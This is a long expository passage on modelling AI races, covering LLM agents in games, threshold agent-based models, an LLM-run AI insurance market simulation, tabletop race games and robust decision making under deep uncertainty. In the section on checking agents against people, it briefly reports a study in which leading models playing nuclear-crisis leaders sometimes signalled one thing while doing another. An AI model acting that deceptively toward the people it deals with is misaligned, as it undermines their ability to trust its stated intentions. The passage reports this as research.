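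Researchers disagree about whether language models will play equilibria. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language-model agents tend to cooperate instead of playing a Nash equilibrium when their instructions cover several rounds and make clear that one side's gain isn't the other's loss. Claude Opus 5's choices fit that description, but the Gemini models' choices don't. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents that learn to predict their opponents from past play and respond well to those predictions will eventually come close to equilibrium.

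The two claims conflict less than they seem to. By the folk theorem, cooperation can be an equilibrium in a repeated game, so cooperative agents may not be departing from equilibrium. The proof also concerns endless interaction, whereas a race of about nine rounds leaves agents little time to learn.

The question matters in practice because language models are becoming players as well as stand-ins for players. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* mentions electricity markets, where such agents are beginning to manage generators and batteries. If companies let language models make decisions about AI development, the behaviour of those models would be direct evidence about the race, and the human experiment would matter less.

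Another difficulty with using language models to imitate human decision-makers is that the results depend heavily on the instructions. Pham and colleagues assigned some models an executive's attitude to risk on a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised unsafe play by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play (a correlation of −0.015). An analyst who gives each simulated company a "cautious" or "bold" leader is therefore adding an influence that the human data don't show and that may decide the outcome.

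The choice of model can matter as much. In a simulated race with these rules and a 60% cap, the rates above imply that about 15% of choices would be unsafe if GPT-5 nano played every company, and 80% if Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did.

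## Building and running an agent-based model

A program that simulates an AI race has much the same parts whether its companies follow fixed rules, fitted formulas or the output of a language model. A model with ten AI developers is small enough to show all of these parts and to run by hand.

The model adapts an example from the sociologist Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in an imagined crowd of 100 joins a riot once a certain number of others have, and that number is the person's *threshold*. In the AI version, each developer accelerates once a given number of rivals have done so.

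### The parts of the program

Each developer is an agent, and its threshold is an *attribute*, a value that can differ between agents. Its *decision rule* is to accelerate if the number of accelerating rivals is at least its threshold.

The modeller then has to decide who observes whom. In the simplest version, every developer sees all the others. The order of updating also needs a choice. Granovetter's crowd decides in steps, with everyone reacting at the same moment to what the others had done by the end of the previous step, which is known as *synchronous* updating. Random events such as accidents or breakthroughs can strike at any step, and the modeller chooses which outputs to record. The program is a loop inside another loop:

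```
for each run:
    set the random seed
    create the developers and give each a threshold
    repeat until nothing changes or time runs out:
        for each developer:
            count the accelerating rivals it can see
            choose to accelerate if the count >= its threshold
        apply all the choices at once
        draw random events, such as accidents
        record how many developers are accelerating
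summarise the recorded outputs over all runs
```

The *random seed* is the number from which the computer generates its sequence of random draws. Anyone who uses the same seed, settings and software should be able to reproduce a run exactly.

### Ten developers by hand

Suppose the ten developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and there are no random events. In the first step, only the developer with threshold 0 accelerates, because it doesn't require any rivals to be accelerating. In the second step, the developer with threshold 1 sees one accelerating rival and joins. With two now accelerating, the developer with threshold 2 joins in the third step, and so on until all ten are accelerating after ten steps.

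If the threshold of 1 becomes 2, the list runs 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. The first developer still accelerates, but each of the others will accelerate only if at least two rivals have, so the race ends with one developer accelerating and nine holding back.

The average threshold is 4.5 in the first group and 4.6 in the second. A model that uses ten copies of the average developer predicts that nobody accelerates in either group, because no copy will go first. With the individual thresholds, all ten developers accelerate in the first group and one does in the second. Averaging removes the developer that starts the race and the chain of slightly more cautious ones that continue it.

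The average can mislead in the other direction too. Ten developers that each have a threshold of 1 are all very eager to race, but none ever does, because each waits for another to start. Granovetter warns that an observer can't safely infer what a group's members want from what the group does. He imagines two crowds that differ by one person, with newspapers reporting "a crowd of radicals" where everyone riots and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens where only one person does.

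The effect of restraining one company therefore depends on which company the regulator chooses. Raising a developer's threshold from 1 to 2 stops nine developers, whereas raising one from 8 to 9 stops only two, the developer itself and the one after it.

These results can be worked out by hand, without running the process step by step. If $F(n)$ is the number of developers with a threshold of $n$ or less, then $n$ accelerating developers in one step become $F(n)$ in the next, and the process stops at the first $n$ for which $F(n)=n$. In the first group, $F(n)$ is one more than $n$ until it reaches ten, so the process stops at ten. In the second, $F(1)=1$, so it stops at one. Simulation becomes useful when the modeller adds features that the formula leaves out.

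### Secrecy, timing and chance

If the first developer accelerates in secret and the developer with threshold 1 doesn't notice, the race again stops at one developer, even with the original thresholds of 0 to 9. Granovetter made the same point about friendship networks, which can matter more than preferences when a small change can tip the outcome.

The order of updating doesn't affect the final result here, because developers never slow down again. It does matter in the game of chicken described earlier, in which each country wants to accelerate only if the other holds back. If both countries start by holding back and then respond to each other at the same moment, both accelerate, then both hold back, and so on forever. If they take turns, the first accelerates, the second holds back, and the model settles at once. The programmer's choice of order therefore determines whether this model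 settles, even if the programmer gave it no thought.

Chance has a less obvious effect. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced Granovetter's all-or-nothing rule with a probability of acting,

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.2(T-L)}},$$

where $T$ is a person's threshold and $L$ is the share of the group already active, both in per cent. They also let active people drop out again. In the stalled group of ten developers, $L$ is 10% and the two nearest thresholds are 20%, so each of those two developers has a 12% chance of accelerating in any step. The chance that at least one new developer joins is about 24% per step. The first developer has a 12% chance of stopping.

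In large groups, this extra randomness made the outcome easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko drew groups of 100 people from a population in which small differences in thresholds can change the outcome of Granovetter's model. Without individual randomness, the riot spread to nearly everyone in a quarter of the groups and failed in the rest. With it, every group ended up rioting, usually within about 25 steps, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was reached, which allowed the riot to keep spreading past a gap in the thresholds.

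Among groups of ten, the share of active members still varied after 100 steps with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 27 without individual randomness. The number of companies at the frontier of AI is closer to ten than to a thousand, so the quirks of individual companies are unlikely to cancel out in a model of their race.

### Why one run is not enough

An analyst rarely knows the thresholds. One way to deal with this is to draw them afresh in each run, with every developer equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 9. This case happens to have an exact answer, which shows what a very large number of runs would converge on:

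| Developers accelerating at the end | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| One | 13% |
| Two to eight | 28% |
| Nine | 0% |
| All ten | 24% |

On average, 3.7 of the ten developers end up accelerating, but fewer than one run in ten ends with three or four. Most runs end near zero or ten. No run can end with nine, because the tenth developer's threshold is never above 9. An analyst who ran the program five times would have about a one in four chance of never seeing all ten accelerate.

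Axelrod reported five runs of each version of his 1986 simulation of social norms, which Galan and Izquierdo later rebuilt. The simulation has 20 agents. Each has a *boldness*, which governs how readily it breaks a rule, and a *vengefulness*, its probability of punishing an offender it has seen. Breaking the rule earns an agent 3 points and takes 1 from every other agent. Punishing an offender takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the offender. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies, the least successful leave none, and small random mutations change some of the copies.

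Agents lose points by punishing and gain nothing directly, so vengefulness tends to die out and the norm collapses. Axelrod's five runs of this first version ended in three quite different ways, but he correctly concluded that the norm collapses. He then added a *metanorm*, under which agents also punish anyone they see letting an offender off. An equivalent for AI would be a penalty for companies that know of a rival's unsafe work and don't report it. With the metanorm, the norm took hold in all five 100-generation runs.

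Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorm version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. At 100 generations the norm held, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. An agent breaks the rule only when its boldness exceeds the chance of being seen. Once boldness has fallen almost to zero, hardly anybody can see the few remaining offences, so an agent that fails to punish them is unlikely to be caught. Vengefulness then drifts downwards until breaking the rule is advantageous again.

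More runs alone would not have revealed this. A thousand runs of 100 generations would have confirmed Axelrod's result with great precision.

Other changes mattered as much as the length of the runs:

- Cutting the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1% made the norm collapse much sooner.
- Dividing the cost and the severity of second-order punishment by ten also made it collapse quickly. Galan and Izquierdo think these payoffs are more realistic, since people grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who fail to grumble.
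- Raising the reward for breaking the rule from 3 to 10 points made the norm hold in almost every run. More agents broke the rule where others could see it, so those who failed to punish were more likely to get caught.
- Axelrod's idea was that successful strategies should spread, which a programmer can code in several ways. With one alternative, in which agents compete in random pairs and the better one leaves a copy, the norm collapsed quickly.

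A simulation of a million generations should not be read as a forecast. Galan and Izquierdo concede that real societies may change too fast for a model's long-run behaviour to apply to them, but they reply that Axelrod's model doesn't specify how much real time a generation represents, so there is no basis for preferring 100 generations either. Their changes to the payoffs and the copying rule reversed the result in far fewer generations, so those findings are harder to dismiss. They also used algebra to find the model's two stable states, one with strict enforcement and one with none, which helped them decide which simulations were worth running.

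### A simulated market for AI insurance

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulate companies that buy AI tools rather than companies that race to build them. They ask whether insurance against losses caused by AI would lead more companies to use AI.

The model has 300 firms of different sizes in 11 industries, four AI vendors, four private insurers and an insurer of last resort. It covers 300 days in 100 rounds. In each round, a firm without AI sees three of the four vendors and may sign a contract with one. Firms that already use AI may buy insurance, renew an expiring contract or stop using AI. A small open language model, Qwen3-8B, makes these choices and bargains over prices. Ordinary code calculates the insurers' quotes and blocks any choice that a firm can't afford or isn't allowed to make.

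The losses are based on 68,058 office tasks that an AI agent carried out, such as cleaning up folders, updating records and drafting emails. A program checked the results, and a formula converted the mistakes into sums of money.

For each of three random seeds, Yuan and colleagues ran the market once with insurance and once without it. The firms and the task failures were the same in both runs, so a lucky draw of accidents can't explain the difference between them. They also ran a version of the insured market in which explicit formulas replaced the language model in every decision. The averages over three seeds were:

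| | No insurance, language-model firms | Insurance, language-model firms | Insurance, rule-based firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 75.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% |
| Firms with insurance at the end | none | 82.1% | 41.4% |
| Bankruptcies among 300 firms | 4.3 | 1.3 | 4.7 |

Among firms run by the language model, insurance raised the final share using AI by about 9 percentage points and prevented about three bankruptcies per run. Averaged over the 300 days, the share using AI was 26 to 30 points higher with insurance, so much of the benefit was that firms adopted sooner.

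The last column weakens the finding. Rule-based firms with access to insurance ended up with almost the same rate of AI use, and about as many bankruptcies, as language-model firms without it. Switching the firms from language models to rules therefore mattered about as much as removing insurance, mostly because rule-based firms bought much less cover. Yuan and colleagues simulated rule-based firms only with insurance available, so the comparison doesn't show whether insurance helps those firms.

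#### Testing the simulation

The model passes all of the many statistical tests that Yuan and colleagues report, but some could hardly have failed. One test rejects the hypothesis that firms look at all four vendors, even though the code never shows a firm more than three. Another confirms that firms renew contracts only at expiry, which the code enforces.

Other tests are more informative. In 61% of the later rounds, AI adoption is highest among large firms and lowest among small ones, compared with about 17% if size made no difference. European statistics also show larger firms adopting AI more. Firms also follow their neighbours, although the effect is tiny. If all of a firm's neighbours used AI instead of none, the language model's score for adopting would be 0.01 to 0.03 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

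The share of firms using AI almost perfectly follows the S-shaped curve typical of the spread of other technologies. However, the program makes adoption harder at the start and eases this friction on a fixed schedule, so part of the S-shape comes from the schedule rather than from firms' decisions. The program is also slightly biased towards the paper's main conclusion, because it lowers the score a firm needs to adopt AI when insurance is available and counts the experience of neighbouring firms at only four-fifths of its value when it isn't.

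Yuan and colleagues tested whether the result depends on particular inputs by changing one input at a time in 14 variations, all with the same seed. Insurance increased AI use by 3.9 to 12.6 points in every variation and never led to more bankruptcies. The direction of the effect seems robust within this model.

The size of the gap is less certain. With that seed, the unmodified model gave a gap of 5.9 points. Giving firms fewer neighbours raised it to 12.6, and giving them more raised it to 12.2. Both lower and higher gains from AI also raised it. Because changing these inputs in either direction widened the gap, much of the change is probably chance variation in a single pair of runs, and three seeds are too few to average it out. In the main comparison, the gap ranged from 5.9 to 13.4 points across the seeds.

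Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, insured firms never become careless, riskier firms aren't more likely to seek cover, and insurers pay valid claims before the program checks whether a firm is bankrupt. The model also leaves out failures that hit all the customers of one vendor at once. That last omission seems the most serious for AI, because insurance works by spreading losses that don't all arrive together. Many companies rely on the same few models, and a fault in one of them could produce thousands of claims in a week.

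### Do language-model agents explain anything?

In one run of the insurance simulation, the language model playing a small technology firm generated "sleep better" as its reason for buying 30 days of cover. Yuan and colleagues see this as consistent with prospect theory, a psychological account in which people give too much weight to unlikely losses. But the model was trained on many explanations of why people buy insurance, so it may produce a fitting one whatever actually caused its choice.

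Epstein warned that reproducing a pattern doesn't show how it really comes about. This is the central worry of Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), who argue in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that language models make the problem worse.

In an ordinary agent-based model, the modeller writes the agents' decision rules, and anyone can compare them with evidence on how people decide. When a language model drives the agents, the rules are encoded in billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to extract them. Many studies instead ask people whether the agents' behaviour looks believable, which tests only the output.

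The distinction matters most for policy. A model that has predicted past outcomes well may be good enough for predicting similar ones, even if its mechanisms differ from those of the real system. An untried policy has no outcomes to compare the model with, so confidence has to come from knowing that the model responds to changes for the same reasons as the real system. The insurance simulation was built to study an untried policy, so by this argument it is least trustworthy on that question.

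The case for language-model agents is that they learned from an enormous record of what people write and do, so they may have picked up regularities that no modeller could write down as rules. Zhao and colleagues grant that this could be true, but argue that without better ways of looking inside the models, nobody can tell whether a given result draws on that knowledge or on something irrelevant. They also accept that every useful model simplifies, and that a simulation can be valuable without explaining anything.

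Defenders of language-model agents could add that handwritten rules are often no better grounded. In the rule-based version of the insurance market, a firm's probability of adopting AI in a given round includes 0.045 times its "technology urgency". The modellers chose that number, and real firms may behave differently. But a sceptic can see the 0.045, argue about it and try 0.09, whereas with a language model they can change the prompt or the model but can't isolate the assumption that produced the result.

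#### Checking the agents against people

One way to make progress is to put language models and people in the same situation and compare their choices, as the race experiment in the previous section did. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) did this with states and organisations. It used four crisis exercises, none about a race to build AI, that instructors had run with students at American universities. Three were about international tensions over the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States.

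Each group of students played one actor, such as China, Qatar or the American Red Cross. In each round, the group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a menu of three to six options. Six language models received the same briefings and menus. The wildfire exercise had one round, and the others had two.

| Share of choices that matched the students' | Round 1 | Round 2 |
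|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from a menu of three to six options would match the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time. The four best models clearly did better than that in the first round, but no model did in the second. This drop is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate an AI race with these agents, because a race consists almost entirely of later rounds, in which each side responds to what has already happened.

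The students are an imperfect standard because they aren't foreign ministers and each role had only one group. A second group might have chosen differently, so nobody knows how high a perfect imitator would score. The study also found a difference in tone that a larger sample probably wouldn't remove. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. That would be a serious bias in a simulation meant to show whether rivals will break an agreement. Models have been less restrained in other simulations. Solopova and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Payne in which leading models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis and sometimes signalled one thing while doing another.

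### When people take the decisions

Modellers can use human players instead of simulating human behaviour. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise about the path to very powerful AI, participants play governments and AI companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

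Usually two teams play as states, normally the United States and China, and two play as technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. Every team chooses up to two actions of any kind, such as proposing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among projects. It can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. Most teams aim to reach *radically transformative AI*, the paper's term for technology that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, another dice roll determines whether it is safe.

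Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve patterns that kept coming back. Several of them concern things that the exact models in earlier sections leave out:

- Espionage was widespread. Governments in particular used cyberattacks to steal research, and a theft in the last turn could overturn the whole race.
- Companies spent much effort telling governments how important safety was and often neglected it themselves.
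- Companies sided with their home governments, so that a race between firms became a race between two national blocs.
- In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system.
- Agreements to slow down were rare. When teams did reach one, at least one of them usually cheated.

In almost all the games, when a team was about to deploy, the facilitator explicitly offered it the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many of the players worked on AI safety or were training to.

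#### Why the games give no frequencies

The first problem with turning such observations into probabilities, for example by reading "quite a few games" as the chance of a pre-emptive attack, is the small number of games. If the 43 games were independent trials, an event that occurred in half of them could have a true frequency anywhere from about 35% to 65%, and an event that never occurred could still have a true frequency of up to about 7%. The games took almost 200 hours in total, so a thousand of them would take more than 4,000 hours, with a room full of players each time. A program like the one with ten developers can do a thousand runs in less than a second.

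Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators drew up the twelve patterns by discussing what they remembered, using those forms and some reports to clients as reminders. If an event occurred in about half of the 17 games, its true frequency could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

The games weren't independent trials either. The same three people designed and ran the game, ruled on what happened and wrote the paper, and they shared lessons as they went. They acknowledge that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They recruited players largely by word of mouth, often among people already interested in the risks of AI.

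Some of the patterns also follow from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and then observed that governments lagged behind. The American team faces an election every two turns, which may partly explain why American policy was less consistent than Chinese policy. Facilitators made it harder for the American team to nationalise a company, and nationalisation was more common in China. These assumptions may all be sensible, but the games can't be evidence for them.

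The finding that the Chinese team acted fairly predictably to reduce risk calls for similar caution, because it may show how a mostly Western group of players imagines a Chinese government. Of the 35 games that didn't take place entirely online, 34 were in Europe or the United States and one was in Singapore.

Games like these are more useful for deciding what a simulation should contain. Neither the RAND model nor Fudenberg and Koh's includes a laggard that can steal the leader's work or attack the leader before it deploys. Someone building an agent-based model could add both actions, then run the model under two alternative rules, one in which no developer ever delays deployment and one in which some do.

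## Sampling many scenarios and reading the totals

A modeller who doesn't know whether developers would ever delay a deployment can run the model both ways. But twenty such yes-or-no uncertainties produce more than a million versions of the model, and most real uncertainties concern numbers that could lie anywhere in a range. Analysts working under deep uncertainty therefore run each policy in the same sample of scenarios and study the results as a whole.

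### From one model to thousands of scenarios

The best-known method of this kind is *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed. It aims for policies that do well enough across many plausible futures, instead of the policy that does best in the likeliest one. An analysis begins with a list under four headings, which RAND's *Water Planning For the Uncertain Future*, a guide for American water managers, abbreviates to XLRM. For the two-country race solved earlier, the list might look like this:

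- **Uncertainties (X)** are things the policymaker can't control, such as the cost $c$ of a reckless race or the chance $x$ that a country on the baseline programme beats an accelerating rival.
- **Levers (L)** are things the policymaker can do, such as promising to share the benefits of AGI or paying for inspections that catch cheating sooner.
- **Relations (R)** are the model itself, whether that is a payoff table or the rules of an agent-based program.
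- **Measures (M)** are the outcomes that count as success or failure, such as whether both countries hold back.

A policy is one setting of the levers. The analyst runs every policy in every scenario, so the number of runs grows quickly. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a study of Californian water demand by Groves and Lempert with 24 policies and 500 scenarios, which makes 12,000 combinations. If the model also contained chance events and needed 100 runs per combination, the total would be 1.2 million runs.

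The simplest way to choose the scenarios is *Monte Carlo sampling*, in which the computer draws each input at random from its range. Small random samples tend to cluster. If the computer draws $c$ at random between 0 and 100 for five scenarios, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five values are above 50, in which case the analyst would learn nothing about mild dangers.

*Latin hypercube sampling* prevents this. The computer divides the range of each input into as many equal slices as there are scenarios, uses every slice exactly once, and pairs up the slices of different inputs at random. Here is a possible sample of five for the two-country race, with $A-B$ fixed at 100 and each value in the middle of its slice:

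| Scenario | $x$ | $c$ | $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ | Prisoner's dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 30 | 45 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.15 | 90 | 35 | No |
| 3 | 0.25 | 10 | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.35 | 70 | 15 | No |
| 5 | 0.45 | 50 | 5 | No |

The method spreads its samples evenly across the range of each input, but it can't do the same for combinations of inputs. Groves and Lempert's model had 16 uncertain inputs. Splitting each one into a low half and a high half gives 65,536 combinations, and 500 scenarios can cover fewer than 1% of them.

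Some studies use far fewer scenarios. A study of the Pecos River in New Mexico used five, which kept the computing manageable and the results easy to explain. But according to RAND, having only five scenarios makes it hard to find the thresholds at which a plan stops working. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *New Generation of Water Planners Confronts Change Along Colorado River* reports that a study of the Colorado basin ran about 100,000 simulations.

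### Models that can't predict

None of those 100,000 simulations is a forecast. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), a RAND paper for the US Army, explains why with a cautionary tale. The Joint Chiefs of Staff commission a definitive combat simulation, and the wisest experts include every detail that might matter. The program grows to several million lines, with hundreds of thousands of inputs, so the staff have time to run only a few cases. Critics find unrealistic outputs, and occasionally someone finds a tiny change that alters the outcome of the battle. Eventually the project becomes too unwieldy to continue, and work begins on its successor.

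Engineers have had great success with enormous simulations of airflow and nuclear explosions because they could check the predictions by experiment. Nobody can test a combat model of a world war by repeated experiment, so adding detail makes the model look more realistic without making it more reliable.

For models of the second sort, Bankes proposed *exploratory modelling*. Each run is "a computational experiment that yields information about the model itself", showing what would follow if a particular set of assumptions were true. The analyst tries many sets of assumptions, and often several models. Bankes's journal article the next year, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), contrasts this with the more common practice of putting established knowledge into one model to make predictions.

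The result should be an argument that a reader can follow and criticise, with model runs as some of its steps. Bankes compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work out an argument but never makes it convincing by itself. In one useful kind of argument, the analyst sets every doubtful assumption against the preferred policy. If audits of AI labs came out ahead even when the analyst assumed the audits were expensive, slow and easy to fool, people would not need to agree on how accurate those assumptions were.

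Outsiders then have to judge the analysis instead of the model's accuracy. *Validation of exploratory modeling*, a RAND abstract, lists three things to check: which models the researchers included, how they sampled from them, and how they reasoned from the experiments to the conclusions. The sampling causes the most trouble when an analyst reports totals.

### A share of scenarios is not a probability

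In the two-country race, the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c.$$

Suppose $A-B$ is still 100 and $x$ is known only to lie between 0 and 0.5. If an analyst draws $x$ uniformly from that range, the left-hand side is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 50.

The analyst also chooses a range of 0 to 50 for $c$. Both sides of the inequality have the same spread, so each is larger half the time, and half of the scenarios are prisoner's dilemmas. A colleague thinks the cost could be as high as 100 and draws $c$ from 0 to 100. Half of the colleague's scenarios have $c$ above 50, where a prisoner's dilemma is impossible. Half of the rest are prisoner's dilemmas, so they make up a quarter of the total.

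The two analysts agree about the countries, the model and the formula. They differ only over where to stop drawing, and one tells the minister "50%" while the other says "25%". Other choices give other answers:

| How the analyst draws $c$ | Share of prisoner's dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 25 | 75% |
| Evenly from 0 to 50 | 50% |
| Evenly from 0 to 100 | 25% |
| Evenly from 0 to 200 | 12.5% |
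| From 1 to 100, with as many scenarios between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 | 64% |

The last row is a natural choice for someone who doesn't even know the order of magnitude of the cost. It covers almost the same range as the third row but gives more than twice the share.

All of these figures assume that $x$ and $c$ vary independently, but a programme that gains more speed by cutting corners may well be more dangerous. If $c$ were always exactly twice the left-hand side of the inequality, both inputs would still cover their full ranges evenly, with $c$ running from 0 to 100, but no scenario would be a prisoner's dilemma.

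A share of scenarios equals a probability if someone believes that the inputs follow the distribution the computer drew them from. An analyst who believed that every cost from 0 to 100 was equally likely, whatever the value of $x$, could report "25%" as a probability. Under deep uncertainty nobody holds such a belief. Usually the team chose the range from 0 to 100 because it couldn't agree to rule anything out, and the program spread the scenarios evenly across it by default.

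#### What more runs can and can't fix

More runs reduce *sampling error*, the error that comes from drawing scenarios at random. If the true share is one half, a result from 1,000 random scenarios typically misses by about 1.6 percentage points, and one from a million misses by about 0.05. More runs don't close the 25-point gap between the two analysts. A report that gives the answer as "50%, plus or minus 1.6" therefore accounts for sampling error but omits the much larger uncertainty shown by that gap.

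If 1,000 runs of a scenario contain no catastrophe, the model's catastrophe rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A catastrophe with a rate of 1 in 1,000 runs would be absent from 37% of such batches. Lowering this upper limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a catastrophe. Even then, the limit applies to the model's catastrophe rate, which may have little to do with the real-world rate.

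Every run of one model also shares that model's structure. *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* (Workman, Darch and colleagues, 2021) describes an example in the large economic models used to calculate the cheapest ways to limit warming. Their scenarios overwhelmingly rely on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, mostly with technologies that hardly exist yet. Earlier work by the same team had traced this reliance to the models' assumptions and structure as much as to the merits of the technologies. A policymaker might easily have mistaken the agreement between scenarios for evidence. Similarly, all the scenarios in the table above assume that somebody builds AGI, so no amount of sampling would show what happens if both countries truly stop.

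Shares can mislead even when the analyst uses them only to rank policies. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to score a policy's robustness, which is to check whether it meets a target in enough scenarios, for instance protecting a city in nine cases out of ten. Suppose one policy works whenever $c$ is below 40 and another works whenever it is above 40. If the analyst draws $c$ evenly from 0 to 50, the first succeeds in 80% of scenarios and the second in 20%, but if the range is 0 to 100, the first succeeds in 40% and the second in 60%.

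### Looking for the conditions of failure

People who practise robust decision making know this. Their main reply is that they sample scenarios to learn which ones go wrong and what those have in common, not to count them. They do this with a technique called *scenario discovery*.

The analyst runs one policy in many scenarios and marks each result as a success or a failure. An algorithm, usually the *patient rule induction method* (PRIM), then looks for a simple description of the failures. PRIM starts with a box that contains every scenario and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures. Each cut gives a smaller box with a higher concentration of failures. The method is called "patient" because the slices are thin, so that one unlucky early cut can't spoil the result.

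The analyst must trade off three qualities when choosing among the boxes. *Density* is the share of scenarios inside the box that are failures. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that the box captures. *Interpretability* mostly means that the box restricts only a few inputs, so that people can remember it.

In the colleague's version of the race, $c$ runs from 0 to 100, and the analyst treats every prisoner's dilemma as a failure. The starting box has a density of 25%. Cutting off the scenarios with $c$ above 90 removes no failures and raises the density to about 28%. After more cuts, the analyst might settle on the box where $c$ is below 40 and $x$ is below 0.3, which has a density of 83% and a coverage of 80%. A prisoner's dilemma is likely when a reckless race would do limited damage and cutting corners helps a lot in winning.

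That description still holds if the colleague stretches the range of $c$ to 200. The overall share of prisoner's dilemmas drops to 12.5%, but the same box still has a density of 83% and a coverage of 80%, because all the new scenarios lie outside it and none is a prisoner's dilemma. The minister therefore learns which facts to find out, instead of getting a percentage that depends on someone's choice of upper limit. The box's figures would still change if the scenarios were clustered inside it, as they are in the last row of the table.

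In this small model the exact formula works better because it gives the true border, a slanted line that no rectangular box can match. PRIM is for models without a formula, where the compromises are harsher. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free software package EMA Workbench, begins with 882 scenarios, of which 89 are of interest. Its first box contains 45 scenarios, all of interest, but it has to restrict six inputs and still misses the other 44.

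Groves and Lempert counted the state's preferred water policy as failing in any scenario where another policy beat it by more than a set amount. They described the failures with two boxes, which restricted only 3 of the 16 inputs. In the "Soft Landing" box the policy built more supply than needed, and in the "Rapid Growth" box it built too little. Together the boxes contained 75% of the failures (their coverage), and 63% and 61% of the scenarios in them were failures (their densities).

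So about four in ten of the scenarios labelled as trouble were fine, and a quarter of the failures fell in the region the analysis presented as safe. Helgeson explains that the researchers accepted this to give decision-makers a picture they could grasp, but points out several drawbacks. With 500 scenarios spread over 16 inputs, the density and coverage figures are only estimates. The boxes describe the failures of one policy, which gives that policy a privileged place in a discussion that should compare policies evenly. The choice of ranges also still affects the result, because an input with a wide range tends to explain more of the variation and is likelier to end up in the description.

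The search also proceeds by small local improvements, which Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2015) liken to lenient hill climbing, so it may stop at a good box when a better one exists elsewhere. A sensible precaution is to draw a fresh set of scenarios and see whether the search finds much the same box.

### Regret

Schlumberger and colleagues describe a second common way to score robustness, which uses regret instead of shares. A policy's *regret* in a given scenario is how much worse it does there than the best available policy would have done. Under the *minimax regret* rule, the analyst finds each policy's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

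The two-country race can supply an example. Let $A=100$, $B=20$ and $x=0.2$, as in the earlier tables. A government can hold back or accelerate, and its advisers can't agree about the danger or about the rival, so they consider three scenarios. The table gives the payoff in each, with the regret in brackets:

| | Rival holds back, $c=10$ | Rival holds back, $c=70$ | Rival accelerates, $c=30$ | Largest regret |
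|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 (14) | 60 (0) | 6 (24) | 24 |
| Accelerate | 74 (0) | 14 (46) | 30 (0) | 46 |

The rule favours holding back because it has the smaller maximum regret. A government that looked only at the worst payoff would accelerate, since its worst payoff is 14 if it accelerates and 6 if it holds back. Neither rule uses probabilities. Adding a hundred near-copies of the first scenario would change every average and every share, but it would not change the largest regrets.

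The choice of scenarios still matters, but only at the extremes. If the cost in the second scenario is 30 instead of 70, accelerating has a payoff of 54 there and a regret of only 6, so the rule favours accelerating. In this example, the rule favours holding back only if the set includes a scenario where the rival holds back and $c$ is above 48. Minimax regret uses only the upper end of the range of $c$, which is the part the two analysts disagreed about when they debated whether to stop at 50 or at 100.

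The choice also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose we add a third policy with payoffs of 0, 0 and 60. Its regret in the first scenario is 74, so nobody would choose it. But its payoff of 60 in the third scenario raises the regret of holding back there to 54, so accelerating now has the smallest maximum regret, at 46. Many decision theorists regard it as a serious flaw that adding a rejected policy can reverse the choice between the other two. Helgeson reports that practitioners expect to repeat the process several times anyway, inventing policies, finding out where each fails, and revising the analysis.

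### A water plan in 4,848 futures

RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* shows how these pieces fit together in a complete application. The district is a water wholesaler whose 26 member agencies serve about 19 million customers. It adopted a long-term plan in 2015 and later paid RAND to find out what might make the plan fail. RAND finished the analysis in early 2020.

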